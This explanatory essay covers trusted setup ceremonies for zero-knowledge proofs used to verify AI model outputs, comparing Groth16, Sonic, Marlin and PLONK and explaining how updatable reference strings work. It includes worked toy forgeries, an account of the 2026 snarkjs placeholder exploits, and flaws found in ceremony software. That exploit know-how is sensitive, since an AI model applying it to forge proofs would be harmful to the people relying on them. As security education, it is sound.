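In *Publicly Auditable MPC-as-a-Service with succinct verification and universal setup*, Kanjalkar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe the problem for services that run programs on private data and prove the results. They write that with a circuit-specific system such as Pinocchio, any bug fix or new feature requires another ceremony. By the same reasoning, an AI model needs a new phase 2 when its equations change, but not when only the values that go into them change.

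Adding or widening a layer changes the circuit's equations. Changing the number format, for example from four bits to eight, also changes them, because the circuit checks that every weight and intermediate value lies in the permitted range. Lookup tables for functions such as the exponential are part of the circuit too, so a developer who switches to a more accurate table has to repeat the circuit-specific setup phase. The same is true of a longer context, the amount of text the model can take in at once, because a circuit has a fixed number of wires, and one built for 1,024 tokens has none for a 1,025th. A provider can prepare circuits for a few lengths and fill up shorter requests with empty tokens, but must then also prove the computation for the empty tokens.

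New weights need no new setup if they enter the circuit as private inputs that match a weight commitment, C_W. After more training, the provider publishes a new C_W. Because C_W is a public input, like the question, the old string and verifying key still work. The same holds for fine-tuning, even when developers train an adapter (a small set of extra weights) and merge it into the main weights, since only the values change. If they keep the adapter separate, it adds multiplications to the circuit, and the old verifying key no longer works.

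A language model repeats one layer design dozens of times with different weights. If the weights are private inputs, a developer who proves each layer separately may need only one phase 2 for all the layers.

A developer can also write the weights into the circuit as constants. In Groth16, only multiplications in which both factors are wires add to the circuit's size. If w₁ is always 2 and w₂ is always −1, the neuron computes y = 2x₁ − x₂, and its two multiplications disappear. For a matrix of a million weights, this saves a million multiplications per token. But the string then depends on the weights, so every retraining needs a new phase 2, and anyone who wants to check that phase 2 started correctly needs to see the weights. This method therefore doesn't work for closed models. It may suit a model with public weights that its developer will never change, and the verifying key then also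 serves as the weight commitment.

### What happens if nobody runs phase 2?

Phase 2 starts with γ and δ both equal to 1, so a developer who forgets it gets a key that looks complete and accepts honest proofs. But anyone can also use the verifying key alone to forge proofs that pass.

With the toy neuron, suppose a forger wants to prove that inputs 2 and 3 give the output 5 instead of 1. The verifying key contains α and β in hidden form, so the forger copies them as A and B. Their product cancels αβ in the verifier's equation, leaving γP + δC = 0. If γ and δ are equal, C = −P solves it. Here P = 2·5 + 3·9 + 5·3 = 52, which is 8 mod 11, so the forger sends C = −8, which is 3 mod 11. The verifier computes 3·2 = 6 on the left and 6 + 8 + 3 = 17, which is also 6 mod 11, on the right. It accepts the proof even though the forger used no weights. With δ = 7, C would have to be −P divided by 7, and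 in a real group nobody can do that division without knowing δ.

Two applications went live with such keys and lost money in early 2026. According to zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected*, both used snarkjs, a popular toolkit for Groth16. When snarkjs creates a key for a new circuit, it sets γ and δ to the same point as a placeholder. The user is then supposed to run a contribution command that randomises δ, but neither team did.

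An attacker emptied Veil, a private payment service, in a single transaction with 29 forged withdrawals of 0.1 ETH each. Rekt News' *DEFAULT SETTINGS* (2026) gives the same total loss of 2.9 ETH, about $5,000 at the time. Days later, people used the same forgery on Foom, a lottery on Ethereum and the linked blockchain Base, and took more than 99.9% of the tokens from each contract. zkSecurity reports that these were white-hat hackers, including a member of its own team, who took the tokens before a thief could. Rekt News' *the unfinished proof* mentions that one person legitimately kept $320,000. zkSecurity values the Foom tokens at $1.4 to $1.5 million, while Rekt News values them at $2.26 million.

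zkSecurity calls these the first known exploits of live zero-knowledge circuits, though it adds that nobody knows whether anyone used an earlier counterfeiting flaw in the cryptocurrency Zcash. The security firm Dedaub then scanned many blockchains for verifying keys with the same fault and found none that still protected significant value.

An outside party can quickly catch this mistake by comparing γ and δ in the verifying key. But the comparison detects only the placeholder, because a δ that one person chose and kept looks just like a δ from an honest ceremony. The 2026 cases also came to light because money disappeared. If somebody forges a proof that a model gave a certain answer, no money goes missing, and the customer may never find out.

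### Strings that contain only powers

A universal string avoids phase 2 because it doesn't depend on the circuit. Groth and colleagues built the first such system for general circuits in 2018. Their string contains only monomials, which are single products of powers of the secrets such as t³, not sums like Groth16's 3 − 2t. A public calculation then specialises the string to any circuit. They also chose this restriction because they proved that a string that hides circuit polynomials, as Groth16's does, cannot be updatable.

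The drawback was the string's length, which grew with the square of the circuit's size because, roughly speaking, the string had to allow for any wire entering any multiplication. A circuit with a million multiplications would need on the order of 10¹² group elements, or 48 terabytes at 48 bytes each. A developer could derive a much shorter string for one circuit, with a length proportional to the circuit's size, but someone first had to produce the long one.

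Sonic (2019) shortened the universal string to a length proportional to the largest circuit it supports. Sonic describes a circuit's wiring with one public polynomial instead of special entries in the string. To check a proof, the verifier needs the value of that polynomial at a random point, but computing it takes as long as reading the whole circuit. The prover therefore computes the value and adds a proof that it is correct, which makes proofs long and proving slow.

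Marlin, from the same year, does the work before the first proof. Kanjalkar and colleagues, who built their own system on Marlin, describe its indexer as a deterministic algorithm that takes the string and a circuit and outputs one key for the prover and one for the verifier. The verifier's key contains commitments to polynomials that encode the circuit. To check a proof, the verifier reads a few openings of these commitments instead of the circuit itself.

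PLONK, also from 2019, simplifies what there is to encode. Groth16, Sonic and Marlin let each multiplication take sums of many wires as its factors, so the wiring can be complicated. In PLONK every gate has two inputs, a and b, and one output, c, and additions get gates of their own. In a simplified version, all gates obey the same equation,

> q·a·b + (1 − q)·(a + b) = c,

where the selector q is 1 for a multiplication and 0 for an addition. The neuron takes three gates: 2·2 = 4, then (−1)·3 = −3, then 4 + (−3) = 1.

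The equation does not guarantee that the 4 entering the third gate is the 4 that left the first. To check this, PLONK numbers every input and output slot, say 7 for the output of the first gate and 3 for the left input of the third. Once the prover has committed to all the values, a hash supplies two random numbers, r and s. The prover computes (value + r × slot number + s) for each slot and multiplies the results together. It then repeats the calculation with the numbers of connected slots swapped. If both slots hold 4, the two products have the same factors in a different order, so they are equal, but if one slot holds 4 and the other 9, the products differ for almost every choice of r and s.

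Groth16 enforces the circuit's wiring through the reference string, whereas a PLONK prover must show in every proof that the wiring is satisfied. The prover can do this with ordinary KZG commitments and openings, which need only powers of t.

### Recomputing a verifying key

The toy string from the previous section, 1, 7, 49 in the field with 101 elements, is enough to compute part of a verifying key for the neuron. The neuron's three gates have selectors 1, 1 and 0. The polynomial q(X) = 50X² + 52X takes these values at X = 1, 2 and 3. For example, q(3) = 450 + 156 = 606 = 6·101, which is 0 modulo 101. The commitment to q is 50·49 + 52·7 = 2,814, which is 87 modulo 101.

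Anyone with the string and the circuit can compute 87 without knowing that t is 7. A dishonest developer who turned the third gate into a multiplication would get selectors 1, 1 and 1 and a commitment of 1. If the developer published a key containing 1 as the neuron's, anyone could repeat the calculation and show that the key is for a different circuit. The rest of the key is made up of similar commitments, including some that record which slots are connected.

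This procedure uses no secret, so nobody has to destroy one, and the placeholder mistake from early 2026 can't occur. With Groth16, outsiders who have the complete record of phase 2 can also check that a key fits its circuit, because each contribution comes with a proof that it has the right form, but they can't check whether anyone still knows δ. A universal system removes that risk but keeps the risk that someone knows t, which Groth16's phase 1 also carries.

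With a universal string, a provider that adds a layer to a hosted model publishes the new circuit, and an evaluator can derive the new verifying key the same day. Nobody has to recruit participants for another setup or decide whether they were independent. The calculation takes longer for larger circuits, so most customers will get the key from someone else. They can rely on it if a few parties with different interests repeat the calculation, because any one of them can prove an error. Outsiders can recompute the key only if the provider publishes the circuit, including the model's architecture.

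Kanjalkar and colleagues aim for one ceremony that lasts for the lifetime of a system, even if its programs keep changing. AI services often update their models and serving software, so they have more to gain from this than most SNARK users.

### What universality costs

The table uses sizes from the survey by Wang and colleagues. It includes two later systems designed for especially short proofs, Vampire and Polymath.

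| System | Year | One string serves | String length | Proof | Proof size on BLS12-381 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | 2016 | one circuit | (a + 2m) G₁, m G₂ | 2 G₁, 1 G₂ | 192 bytes |
| Sonic | 2019 | all circuits up to a limit | 4M G₁, 4M G₂ | 20 G₁, 16 F | 1,472 bytes |
| Marlin | 2019 | all circuits up to a limit | (3k + 3) G₁, 2 G₂ | 13 G₁, 8 F | 880 bytes |
| PLONK | 2019 | all circuits up to a limit | 3N G₁, 1 G₂ | 7 G₁, 7 F | 560 bytes |
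| Vampire | 2022 | all circuits up to a limit | (12M + k) G₁, (4M + k) G₂ | 4 G₁, 2 F | 256 bytes |
| Polymath | 2024 | one circuit | (2a + 24m) G₁ | 3 G₁, 1 F | 176 bytes |

G₁ and G₂ stand for elements of the two groups that a pairing combines, and F stands for field elements. The circuit has a wires, m multiplications, and N gates including additions, and k is the number of nonzero entries in the matrices that describe it. M is the largest number of multiplications the string supports.

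Many proof systems use the elliptic curve BLS12-381, on which an element of G₁ takes 48 bytes, an element of G₂ takes 96, and a field element takes 32. Many published figures are instead for BN254, a curve with smaller elements, on which a Groth16 proof takes 128 bytes. IETF's *Pairing-Friendly Curves* (2026) puts the security of BN254 at no more than 100 bits, meaning that an attack takes at most about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, although many software libraries had adopted it as a 128-bit curve.

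That estimate may now be far too generous. On 6 December 2026, researchers at the Ethereum Foundation warned that BN254 "should now be treated as insecure" even against attackers without a quantum computer, according to CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026). They did not explain the weakness or what resources an attack would need, according to White's *Assume it's cooked*. One of them, Justin Drake, had also called BLS12-381 exposed a few days earlier, in a message that appears in The Block's *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps* (2026), but he labelled that part speculation. A universal string does not protect against such an attack, because anyone who can compute t from tG can break every system in the table.

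A PLONK proof is 368 bytes longer than a Groth16 proof. The difference hardly matters for AI, where many chatbot replies are longer than 368 bytes. It matters more on a blockchain, where users pay for each byte and each step of checking, and this is one reason Groth16 remains popular there.

The prover's extra work is the more serious drawback. Most of this work is multiplying group elements from the string by numbers. For each multiplication in the circuit, a Groth16 prover does three such operations in G₁ and one in G₂, which takes about as much work as three in G₁. It also does one in G₁ for each wire. For the version of PLONK in the table, the prover does about eleven operations for each gate. Models consist largely of weighted sums, and a sum with 1,000 weights takes 1,000 multiplications and 999 additions. Groth16 handles the additions without extra operations, so its prover does the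 equivalent of 7,000 or 8,000 G₁ operations, while PLONK's does about 22,000.

A factor of about three is a lot when proving already takes far more computation than running the model. But that figure is for the basic design, and newer PLONK-type systems narrow the gap with custom gates that multiply and add in one step. The gap also depends on which systems are compared. Kanjalkar and colleagues compared their Marlin-based system with an earlier one that used a circuit-specific string of the Pinocchio type. Proving took about as long in both, and the Marlin-based system's proofs were a third of the size.

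### What the size limit means

A universal string works for every circuit up to a size limit. The limit exists because a KZG commitment needs one entry of the string for each coefficient of the polynomial. The toy string 1, 7, 49 covers polynomials up to degree 2, which is enough for the selectors of three gates. A fourth gate needs a polynomial of degree 3, and so an entry for t³, which is 343, or 40 modulo 101. Someone who knows t can compute this entry, but in a real group nobody else can, for the same reason that nobody can make the string by hashing.

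The limit also depends on the proof system. The version of PLONK in the table commits to some polynomials about three times as long as the circuit, so a string with three million entries supports a million gates. That string takes up 144 MB on BLS12-381. Marlin needs three string entries for each nonzero entry in the circuit's matrices, so a circuit with dense wiring reaches the limit with fewer multiplications than a sparsely wired one.

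A developer with a small circuit can use the start of the string and ignore the later entries. But nobody can lengthen the string without knowing t, and updates only add fresh randomness to the existing entries. A developer whose circuit outgrows the string can look for a longer one from another ceremony. It then has to commit to its weights again, because a commitment made with one secret can't be used with a string made from another, and evaluators have to link their earlier test results to the new C_W. Alternatively, the developer can split the computation into pieces that fit and prove that each piece starts from the values the previous one ended with.

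## How is a string updated, and why is one honest contributor enough?

Anyone can change the secret t in a string of powers, although lengthening the string requires knowing t. A contributor picks a random number x, turns the string for t into the string for x·t without learning t, and erases x. Because x is erased, nobody has all the factors of the new secret. Someone who kept or stole t can still forge proofs under the old string, but not under the new one.

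### Adding a share to a string

The string's entries are S₀ = G, S₁ = tG, S₂ = t²G and so on. The contributor's share of the setup secret is a number x. The contributor leaves S₀ unchanged and multiplies every later entry Sᵢ by xⁱ. (In the notation with g^t, this means raising the entry to the power xⁱ.) Since xⁱ·tⁱ = (xt)ⁱ, the new entries N₁, N₂, … are (xt)G, (xt)²G and so on.

Ng, Moreno-Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *Lite-PoT*, describe a setup that starts from the secret 1, which everybody knows, so that every entry is G. With four entries in the toy group modulo 101, the starting string is 1, 1, 1, 1. The first contributor picks 7 and gets 1, 7, 49, 40, because 343 leaves 40. The second picks 5, whose powers are 1, 5, 25 and 24, and multiplies entry by entry:

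> 1·1 = 1
>
> 7·5 = 35
>
> 49·25 = 1,225, which leaves 13
>
> 40·24 = 960, which leaves 51

The result, 1, 35, 13, 51, consists of the powers of 35. The second contributor did not need to know 7. The first could find the 5 by dividing 35 by 7, but only because the toy group doesn't hide these values. In a real group, nobody can feasibly compute x from the two strings.

The contributor then publishes X = xG and a proof of knowledge of x. In the protocol that most ceremonies follow, the proof is xR, where R is a group element obtained by hashing X. Because R comes from a hash, nobody knows which multiple of G it is, and computing xR from X and R without x is a Diffie–Hellman problem. If R is 60 in the toy group, the contributor with share 5 publishes 5 × 60 = 300, which reduces to 98.

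R has to depend on X. If everyone used the same R, a cheater could add two other people's X values, add their proofs, and present the sums as a new share whose secret nobody knows. After publishing the proof, the contributor erases x.

### What an observer checks

Anyone who has the old string, the new string, X and xR can test the update with pairings:

> e(N₁, G) = e(S₁, X)
>
> e(xR, G) = e(R, X)
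>
> e(Nᵢ₊₁, G) = e(Nᵢ, N₁) for every i

The first equation shows that the new string was built from the old one. The second shows that the contributor knew x, and the third is the same pattern check that a developer runs on an auditor's string. In the toy example, 35·1 equals 7·5, and 98·1 equals 60·5 modulo 101.

The observer must also check that N₁ is not zero. A contributor who picks x = 0 produces the string 1, 0, 0, 0, which passes all three equations. Everybody can then see that the secret is 0, and no later contributor can change it, since 0 times anything is 0.

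The *KZG10 Ceremony audit report*, a review of code for a ceremony of the blockchain Ethereum, adds that every entry must lie in the correct group. Elliptic curves often contain points outside the group that the proofs use, including some that give zero when a few copies are added together. An attacker could plant a point that gives zero when three copies are added, and a contributor who multiplied it by their secret x would reveal the remainder when x is divided by 3.

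Checking the pattern entry by entry takes two pairings per entry, so a string with a million entries needs about two million. The observer can instead pick a random number r after seeing the string and check all the entries at once. For the toy string with r = 2, the observer adds up N₁ + 2N₂ + 4N₃ = 35 + 26 + 204 = 265, which leaves 63 when divided by 101. The sum shifted by one place, N₀ + 2N₁ + 4N₂ = 1 + 70 + 52 = 123, leaves 22. In a string of powers of 35, the first sum must be 35 times the second, and 22·35 = 770 also leaves 63. If the last entry were 52 instead of 51, the first sum would leave 67 and the check would fail. For a string with a million entries, this check takes two pairings and about a million multiplications, which are much faster to compute than pairings.

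Without such shortcuts, checking a single update to a string for 2²¹ (about two million) multiplications takes 55 minutes, according to Bowe, Gabizon and Miers, who designed the standard protocol in 2017. They expected the coordinator to run the check, along with any outsiders who wanted to. *Trust, But Verify When Using the Powers of Tau* (Baghery, 2025) argues that this is not enough, and that either every end user or every contributor has to verify the final string. It offers a faster, batched algorithm for doing so.

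A dishonest coordinator could collect a hundred honest contributions and then publish the powers of a number it chose itself. That string would have the correct pattern, so only someone who compared it with the record of contributions would notice the substitution. Nobody knows in advance which contributor is honest, so if users leave the comparison to the contributors, every contributor has to make it.

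### Why one erased share is enough

Suppose a third contributor adds the share 3. The secret becomes 35·3 = 105, which is 4 modulo 101, and the string becomes 1, 4, 16, 64. If the first and third contributors kept their shares and pool them, they know that the secret is 21x, where x is the share the second contributor erased. Each of the 100 possible values of x gives a different product, so knowing 21 does not narrow down the secret. The published strings also depend on x, but only in hidden form.

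A forger doesn't need the secret itself, though. To open a KZG commitment falsely at a point z, it is enough to have 1/(T − z) times G, where T is the secret of the final string. Suppose the two colluders found some way to compute this element. Since T = 21x, they could multiply it by 21:

> 21 · 1/(21x − z) = 1/(x − z/21)

The result is the element that a forger needs at the point z/21 for a different string, G, xG, x²G and so on. The second contributor would have made this string by working alone and then erasing x. The colluders can compute it from the published strings by dividing out their own shares. Any method of forging proofs under the joint string would therefore also work against the honest contributor's string. This makes the joint string at least as secure as the honest contributor's, however many of the others cheated.

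The order of the contributions does not matter, because 7·5·3 is the same product in any order. A later break-in to the honest contributor's computer does no harm, as long as x has been erased. An extra contribution that passes the checks can't weaken the string, so an organiser has no security reason to turn anyone away, including the developer whose proofs will use the string.

The argument works only if the colluders know 7 and 3, since otherwise they could not divide them out. This is one reason for the proof of knowledge, and the other is to stop the last contributor from discarding everyone else's contributions.

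A dishonest last contributor could ignore the existing string and publish the powers of 2, which are 1, 2, 4, 8. These have the right pattern, but the contributor must also prove knowledge of the share that turns the previous secret into 2. If the previous secret was 35, that share is 2/35, which is 52 modulo 101 because 35·52 = 1,820 leaves a remainder of 2. Anyone who knows both 2 and 52 can divide 2 by 52 to get 35, which nobody knows. So the last contributor can add a share but can't cancel the earlier ones.

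The last contributor can still try many values of x and publish whichever string it likes best, such as one whose second entry starts with ten zeros. Wang and colleagues describe early protocols that prevented this by making everyone commit to a share before the setup began. The organisers therefore had to know all the participants in advance, and everyone had to stay online for the whole setup, which could take days.

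The precaution is unnecessary for a string of plain powers. A forger who could exploit a string after biasing it with their own x could also forge a proof for the original string. They would apply x in private, forge a proof for the biased string and convert that proof back, as the colluders did with 21.

### Strings that nobody can update

Updating works because each entry contains a single power of the secret, so the contributor knows what to multiply it by. Suppose instead that a string contains (t² + t)G but neither t²G nor tG. An update with x has to produce (x²t² + xt)G. Multiplying the old entry by x² makes only the first term correct, and multiplying it by x makes only the second correct.

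In 2018 Groth and colleagues proved that no cleverer method can get around this without giving the game away. If an update procedure existed, anyone could run it with an x of their choice and then subtract x times the old entry from the new one:

> (x²t² + xt) − x(t² + t) = (x² − x)t²

They know x² − x, so they can divide by it to get t²G, and from that tG. For example, working modulo 101 with t = 7 and x = 5, the old entry is t² + t = 56 and the new one is x²t² + xt = 13 + 35 = 48. Subtracting 5·56 from the new entry gives −232, which is 71 modulo 101, and dividing by x² − x = 20 gives 49, which is t².

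An update procedure would therefore hand out the separate powers, which some proof systems mix together precisely to keep them from the prover. For Pinocchio, the circuit-specific system behind the Sudoku sale, Groth and colleagues worked out the forgery. In the neuron's circuit, Z is (X − 1)(X − 2) = X² − 3X + 2, and the forger chooses

> L = X, R = X, O = 3X − 2, Q = 1.

The polynomials L, R, O and Q satisfy L·R − O = Q·Z. An honest prover can build L, R and O only from the wires' entries, so the public inputs and the output limit what they can be. A forger with the separate powers can subtract whatever the public wires contribute and still reach the same totals. The same four polynomials then pass as a proof that the neuron turns inputs 2 and 3 into 5, or into any other output. Pinocchio therefore cannot be both sound and updatable.

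Groth16 has the same difficulty once phase 2 has begun. Its string's entry for the weight w₁ is β(2 − t)/δ times G. To multiply t by x, a contributor would have to turn this entry into β(2 − xt)/δ times G. The contributor could then subtract x times the old entry to get 2(1 − x)β/δ times G, and from that β/δ times G, which a sound string must not contain by itself. A contributor can update the secret δ because it divides whole entries, which can be divided again. So someone who distrusts an existing Groth16 key can add a share to δ, but adding one to t means running all of phase 2 again.

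*Sonic*, Marlin and PLONK use strings that contain only powers, so anyone can update them at any time.

### Groth16 without a random beacon

The argument about dividing out shares does not carry over directly to Groth16. Its setup has several secrets, one of which appears as a divisor, and an attacker can watch phase 1 finish before choosing what to do in phase 2. Bowe, Gabizon and Miers dealt with biased strings by taking the last share of each phase from a random beacon, a public source of random numbers that nobody can predict or influence, so that no contributor could choose a share to bias the result.

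Good beacons are hard to build, so many projects used the hash of a recent blockchain block, which block producers can influence. Kohlweiss, Maller and colleagues (2021), in *Snarky Ceremonies*, showed that Groth16 does not need a beacon. They did not require the final string to be uniformly random, only that its bias not help anyone forge a proof.

Their definition is a game. The attacker may start from any string, add its own updates, and ask an honest party for updates as often as it likes. It may end phase 1 once the chain includes at least one honest update, and the same rules then apply to phase 2. The attacker wins if it produces an acceptable proof without knowing the private inputs.

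To show that no efficient attacker wins, Kohlweiss and colleagues assume that the hash function is ideal and that the attacker can make new group elements only by adding up multiples of elements it has already seen. The attacker's forged proof is then a known combination of entries in the string, and the verifier's equation becomes a polynomial in the honest parties' shares. If this polynomial is zero everywhere, the multiples that the attacker used for the private wires are valid private inputs, so the attacker knew those inputs, which include the weights when the claim is about a model.

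If the polynomial is zero only at the actual shares, anyone could solve it for a share and so extract a secret from its published powers, which the proof assumes is infeasible. The equation also contains the attacker's own shares, which the proofs of knowledge supply. Bowe and colleagues had shown only that an attacker working in isolation must know its share. In a real ceremony, the attacker also sees other people's proofs and many group elements without knowing which multiples of the generator they are, so Kohlweiss and colleagues had to prove a stronger version.

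The result requires at least one honest contributor in each phase, who need not be the same person in both. It also covers ceremonies that have already used a weak beacon, because the beacon counts as another contributor that may be malicious.

Even with a perfect beacon, the setup needs at least one honest contributor. The beacon's number is public, so contributors who all colluded could multiply it by their own shares to recover the setup secret. Wang and colleagues write that a secure beacon keeps the protocol secure even if all the participants are malicious, but this can't be true of the setup secret.

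Only the outside parties need an honest contributor, since the developer can protect its weights by checking the string, as Fuchsbauer showed.

### Who should contribute for which outside party

Outside parties rarely agree on whom to trust, but with an updatable string they don't need to, because each doubter can add a share and rely on having erased it. Kohlweiss and colleagues note that this contributor only needs to check the updates made after its own. In the toy example, the contributor with share 5 keeps the value 35 and doesn't need to know where the 7 came from. When the final string has 4 as its second entry, the contributor checks the proof that someone multiplied 35 by a share they knew, and checks the pattern of the final string.

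A lone auditor can generate the string, but then only that auditor can trust the proofs. Several verifiers need a joint protocol that is secure as long as one party is honest, according to *Benchmarking the Setup of Updatable zk-SNARKs* (2023), a set of slides from KU Leuven.

A developer might prefer a string made by the auditor alone, because the auditor could then have forged any leaked proof, which would make it worthless as evidence against the developer. If the auditor may later want to show the proofs to a court, the developer should add its own share to the string before making any proofs. Neither could forge a proof without the other, and the court would only have to believe that the two did not collude.

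Two rival states that want to check each other's claims about training runs can make a string with one share each. Each can accept the other's proofs because forging one would take both shares. Each also has a reason to erase its own share, since the other could forge proofs if a spy copied it. If a third state can't rule out that the two have a shared interest in deceiving it, it should add a share of its own.

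Nobody can name the right contributors for the general public in advance, so the series has to stay open to new ones. PSE's *Perpetual Powers of Tau* describes such a series, in which a coordinator passes the string from one contributor to the next and verifies each response. A customer who can't contribute can check the list for a few contributors unlikely to conspire with the developer, such as a competitor, a consumer group and a foreign university.

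A coordinator can refuse contributors, and the developer would be a poor choice of coordinator for strings used in proofs about AI models. *Powers-of-Tau to the People* (Nikolaenko, Ragsdale and colleagues, 2022) replaces the coordinator with a program on a blockchain that checks each update, so anyone who pays the transaction fees can contribute. The fees grow with the length of the string. Ng and colleagues report that a contribution to a string with 2¹⁰ entries cost $315.

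Their own design reduces the cost by having the program check only the proof of knowledge at first. If anyone later finds that the string has the wrong pattern, they can submit a short proof of the fault, and the program returns to the previous string. This makes strings with up to 32,768 (2¹⁵) entries practical. The version of PLONK in the table above needs three entries for each gate, so such a string covers about 11,000 gates, enough for five neurons with 1,000 weights each. For a string long enough for a language model, somebody still has to coordinate the contributions off the blockchain.

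### What an update breaks

An update changes the secret, so anything computed from the old string stops working with the new one. The commitment to p(X) = X² + 3 was 52 under the secret 7. Under 35 it is 13 + 3 = 16. The part of the neuron's verifying key that records its selectors was 87 and becomes 50·13 + 52·35 = 2,470, which reduces to 46. Both honest and forged openings of the old commitment fail under the new string.

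Anyone can recompute the verifying key, because the circuit is public, but only someone with the polynomial can make the new weight commitment. Even the contributor who picked 5 can't turn 52 into 16. They would have to multiply the 49 that came from X² by x² and leave the constant 3 unchanged, and 52 does not show how much came from each. The developer therefore has to do roughly one group multiplication per weight. For Llama 4 Maverick, that would be 400 billion multiplications after every update, even one from a single sceptical customer.

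The developer then has to convince evaluators that the new commitment contains the model they tested. It can hash the two commitments to get a point and open both there. If they contain different polynomials, the two values will almost certainly differ. In the toy example with the point 2, the old commitment 52 and the new commitment 16 both open to 7. The opening for the new commitment is 35 + 2 = 37. It passes the check because 16 − 7 = 9, and 37·(35 − 2) = 1,221 also leaves 9 when divided by 101.

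But this link depends on the old string. A developer who knew the old secret could open the old commitment to whatever value the new weights give, and so pass off an untested model as the tested one. A doubter who joined because it suspected the earlier contributors has no reason to accept the link, so the evaluators have to repeat their tests against the new commitment to convince it.

The developer can avoid this by publishing an ordinary hash of the weights at the time of the tests. The hash does not depend on any reference string, so it stays valid after every update. After an update, the developer proves once that the newly committed weights have the published hash. This requires computing the hash inside a circuit, which takes a lot of computation for hundreds of billions of weights.

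Proofs from before the update still pass with the old verifying key, but they are only as trustworthy as the old contributors. A provider could keep sending customers proofs under the old string, so anyone who added a share because they distrusted those contributors needs to accept only proofs made under a string that includes it.

Providers therefore can't adopt every contribution as it arrives. The series can always stay open, while the provider switches to the latest string on a schedule. Switching takes the least extra work when a new version of the model is released, because the provider has to commit to new weights anyway. A regulator that contributes the day after a release must then wait for the next release or require the provider to commit to the same weights again. The published strings also have to remain available in the meantime, because nobody can update a lost string. Wang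 and colleagues found that many projects had lost the records of their ceremonies, in some cases even the final string.

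## What must still be trusted after a ceremony?

The one-honest-contributor argument is a mathematical proof, but people have to carry out the setup it describes. Wang and colleagues therefore separate the setup protocol from the ceremony. The protocol specifies which numbers each contributor computes and publishes, and it comes with a security proof. The ceremony is the event itself, which depends on people to write the software, recruit the contributors and keep the record online.

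The security proof covers only the protocol. Anyone who relies on the string must also trust that at least one contributor acted independently, ran working software and erased their share, and that the published string is the one the contributors made. Even a faultless ceremony doesn't protect against a design flaw in the proof system or against someone finding a way to compute t from tG.

### The main ceremonies

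In 2016, Zcash, a cryptocurrency with private payments, held what may have been the first ceremony, for its original payment scheme, Sprout. Six people took part, and any one of them could halt the setup by dropping out. Wang and colleagues give the duration as six days in their text but two days in their table. The contributors computed on machines that were never connected to a network, exchanged data on discs burned by a separate laptop, and destroyed the laptops afterwards.

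Zcash used Groth16 for Sapling, the scheme that followed in 2018, along with the two-phase protocol of Bowe, Gabizon and Miers, which lets contributors join and leave during the ceremony. The Perpetual Powers of Tau ceremony began in 2019 for Semaphore, an Ethereum project for anonymous membership proofs. It covers only phase 1 and still accepts contributions. Aztec, a company that builds private payments on Ethereum, finished its own string of powers in January 2020. Ethereum held its KZG ceremony in 2023 to support cheap temporary data storage, and contributors could take part from a web browser.

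The figures in the table come from Wang and colleagues, apart from some of the dates.

| Ceremony | Held | Contributions | Curve | Cost of one contribution | Complete record still public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zcash Sprout | 2016 | 6 | BN254 | 7 GB | yes |
| Zcash Sapling, phase 1 | 2018 | 87 | BLS12-381 | 1.1 GB, 2.5 hours | yes |
| Zcash Sapling, phase 2 | 2018 | 91 | BLS12-381 | 741 MB, 40 minutes | yes |
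| Perpetual Powers of Tau | since 2019 | 80 | BN254 | 97 GB, 24 hours | no |
| Aztec | 2019–2020 | 176 | BN254 | 5.71 GB, 3.3 hours | yes |
| Ethereum KZG | 2023 | 141,416 | BLS12-381 | 7.21 MB, 3 minutes | yes |

Ethereum's ceremony could attract so many people because its string is short. A string for a large model is much longer, so a contribution takes a day and few people volunteer.

### Contributors and their software

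Suppose each contributor has a 90% chance of keeping or leaking their share, independently of the others. The probability that all six Sprout contributors do so is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. For Aztec's 176 contributors, it is about one in a hundred million. On these assumptions, a large group is much safer than a small one whose members are equally careless, but the calculation doesn't hold if the failures have a common cause.

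Collusion is one way that all of a ceremony's participants could fail together. Zcash tried to make it implausible by choosing people with different interests, including academics, members of its own team, the whistleblower Edward Snowden and Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer who openly criticized the ceremony. Ethereum relied on having many contributors, but they signed in with an Ethereum or GitHub account, so its 141,416 contributions may include several from the same person.

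Shared software is a more likely common cause of failure. If everybody runs the same program and it secretly sends each share to the coordinator, all the contributors are compromised, however honest they are. Ethereum had ten implementations of its contribution software, some written by community members in different languages, which Wang and colleagues present as a model. Many other projects documented their protocols too poorly for anyone to write a second implementation, so contributors had to run the organisers' code.

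In *KZG Powers Of Tau Ceremony Review* (2023), the security firm Sigma Prime reported 15 issues in the server that coordinated Ethereum's ceremony and the website that most people would use. The critical one would have let a single contributor ruin the string for everybody by choosing the share 0, which turns every later entry into zero. The server tried to block this share by comparing the submitted bytes with the standard encoding of the zero element, but an attacker could send 96 zero bytes, an invalid encoding that did not match. The decoding library reported an error, but the server ignored it and kept its default value, which was the zero element.

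The developers fixed this. Sabotage of this kind is easy to see, since anyone can recognise a string of zeros. Sigma Prime also found that the function that generates the shares expanded the contributor's randomness to 64 bytes but read only 32 of them, which made some shares slightly more likely than others. The effect was minor, but a worse mistake in the same function could make every share guessable without leaving a visible trace in the string. An attacker could check each guess against the xG that each contributor publishes.

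### The coordinator and the record

All the ceremonies that Wang and colleagues studied used a central coordinator. A coordinator decides whose turn it is and can reject contributors, and an attacker who overloads its server can stop everybody from contributing. In Ethereum's ceremony, Sigma Prime found that the server identified users by a token sent without encryption. Anybody who intercepted a token could have submitted a contribution in that user's place, while the user believed that their own share was in the string. The developers put the server behind an encrypted connection. Contributors can protect themselves by checking that their own xG is in the published record.

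Checking a ceremony's record is voluntary in the usual protocol and often no longer possible. In Wang and colleagues' table of ceremonies, 15 of the 37 named entries lack a complete public transcript. One of them is the Perpetual Powers of Tau, which many other setups build on.

Without the transcript, outsiders can check the string's structure but not whether anyone they trust contributed to it. An auditor choosing a string for proofs about a model should therefore download the whole transcript, verify it once and keep a copy, because the organisers may not keep theirs.

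### A flaw that an honest ceremony could not cure

Even if Sprout's ceremony was entirely honest, its parameters allowed anyone to counterfeit coins. The flaw was in the proof system, a variant of Pinocchio that Eli Ben-Sasson and colleagues published in 2014.

A proof in this system contains pairs of group elements. The prover computes the first element of a pair by multiplying each private wire's entry in the string by the wire's value and adding the results. The second element must be α times the first, where α is another secret of the setup. The string also contains α times each private wire's entry, so the prover can compute the second element in the same way. The verifier adds the public wires' entries to the first element and uses the sum in later checks.

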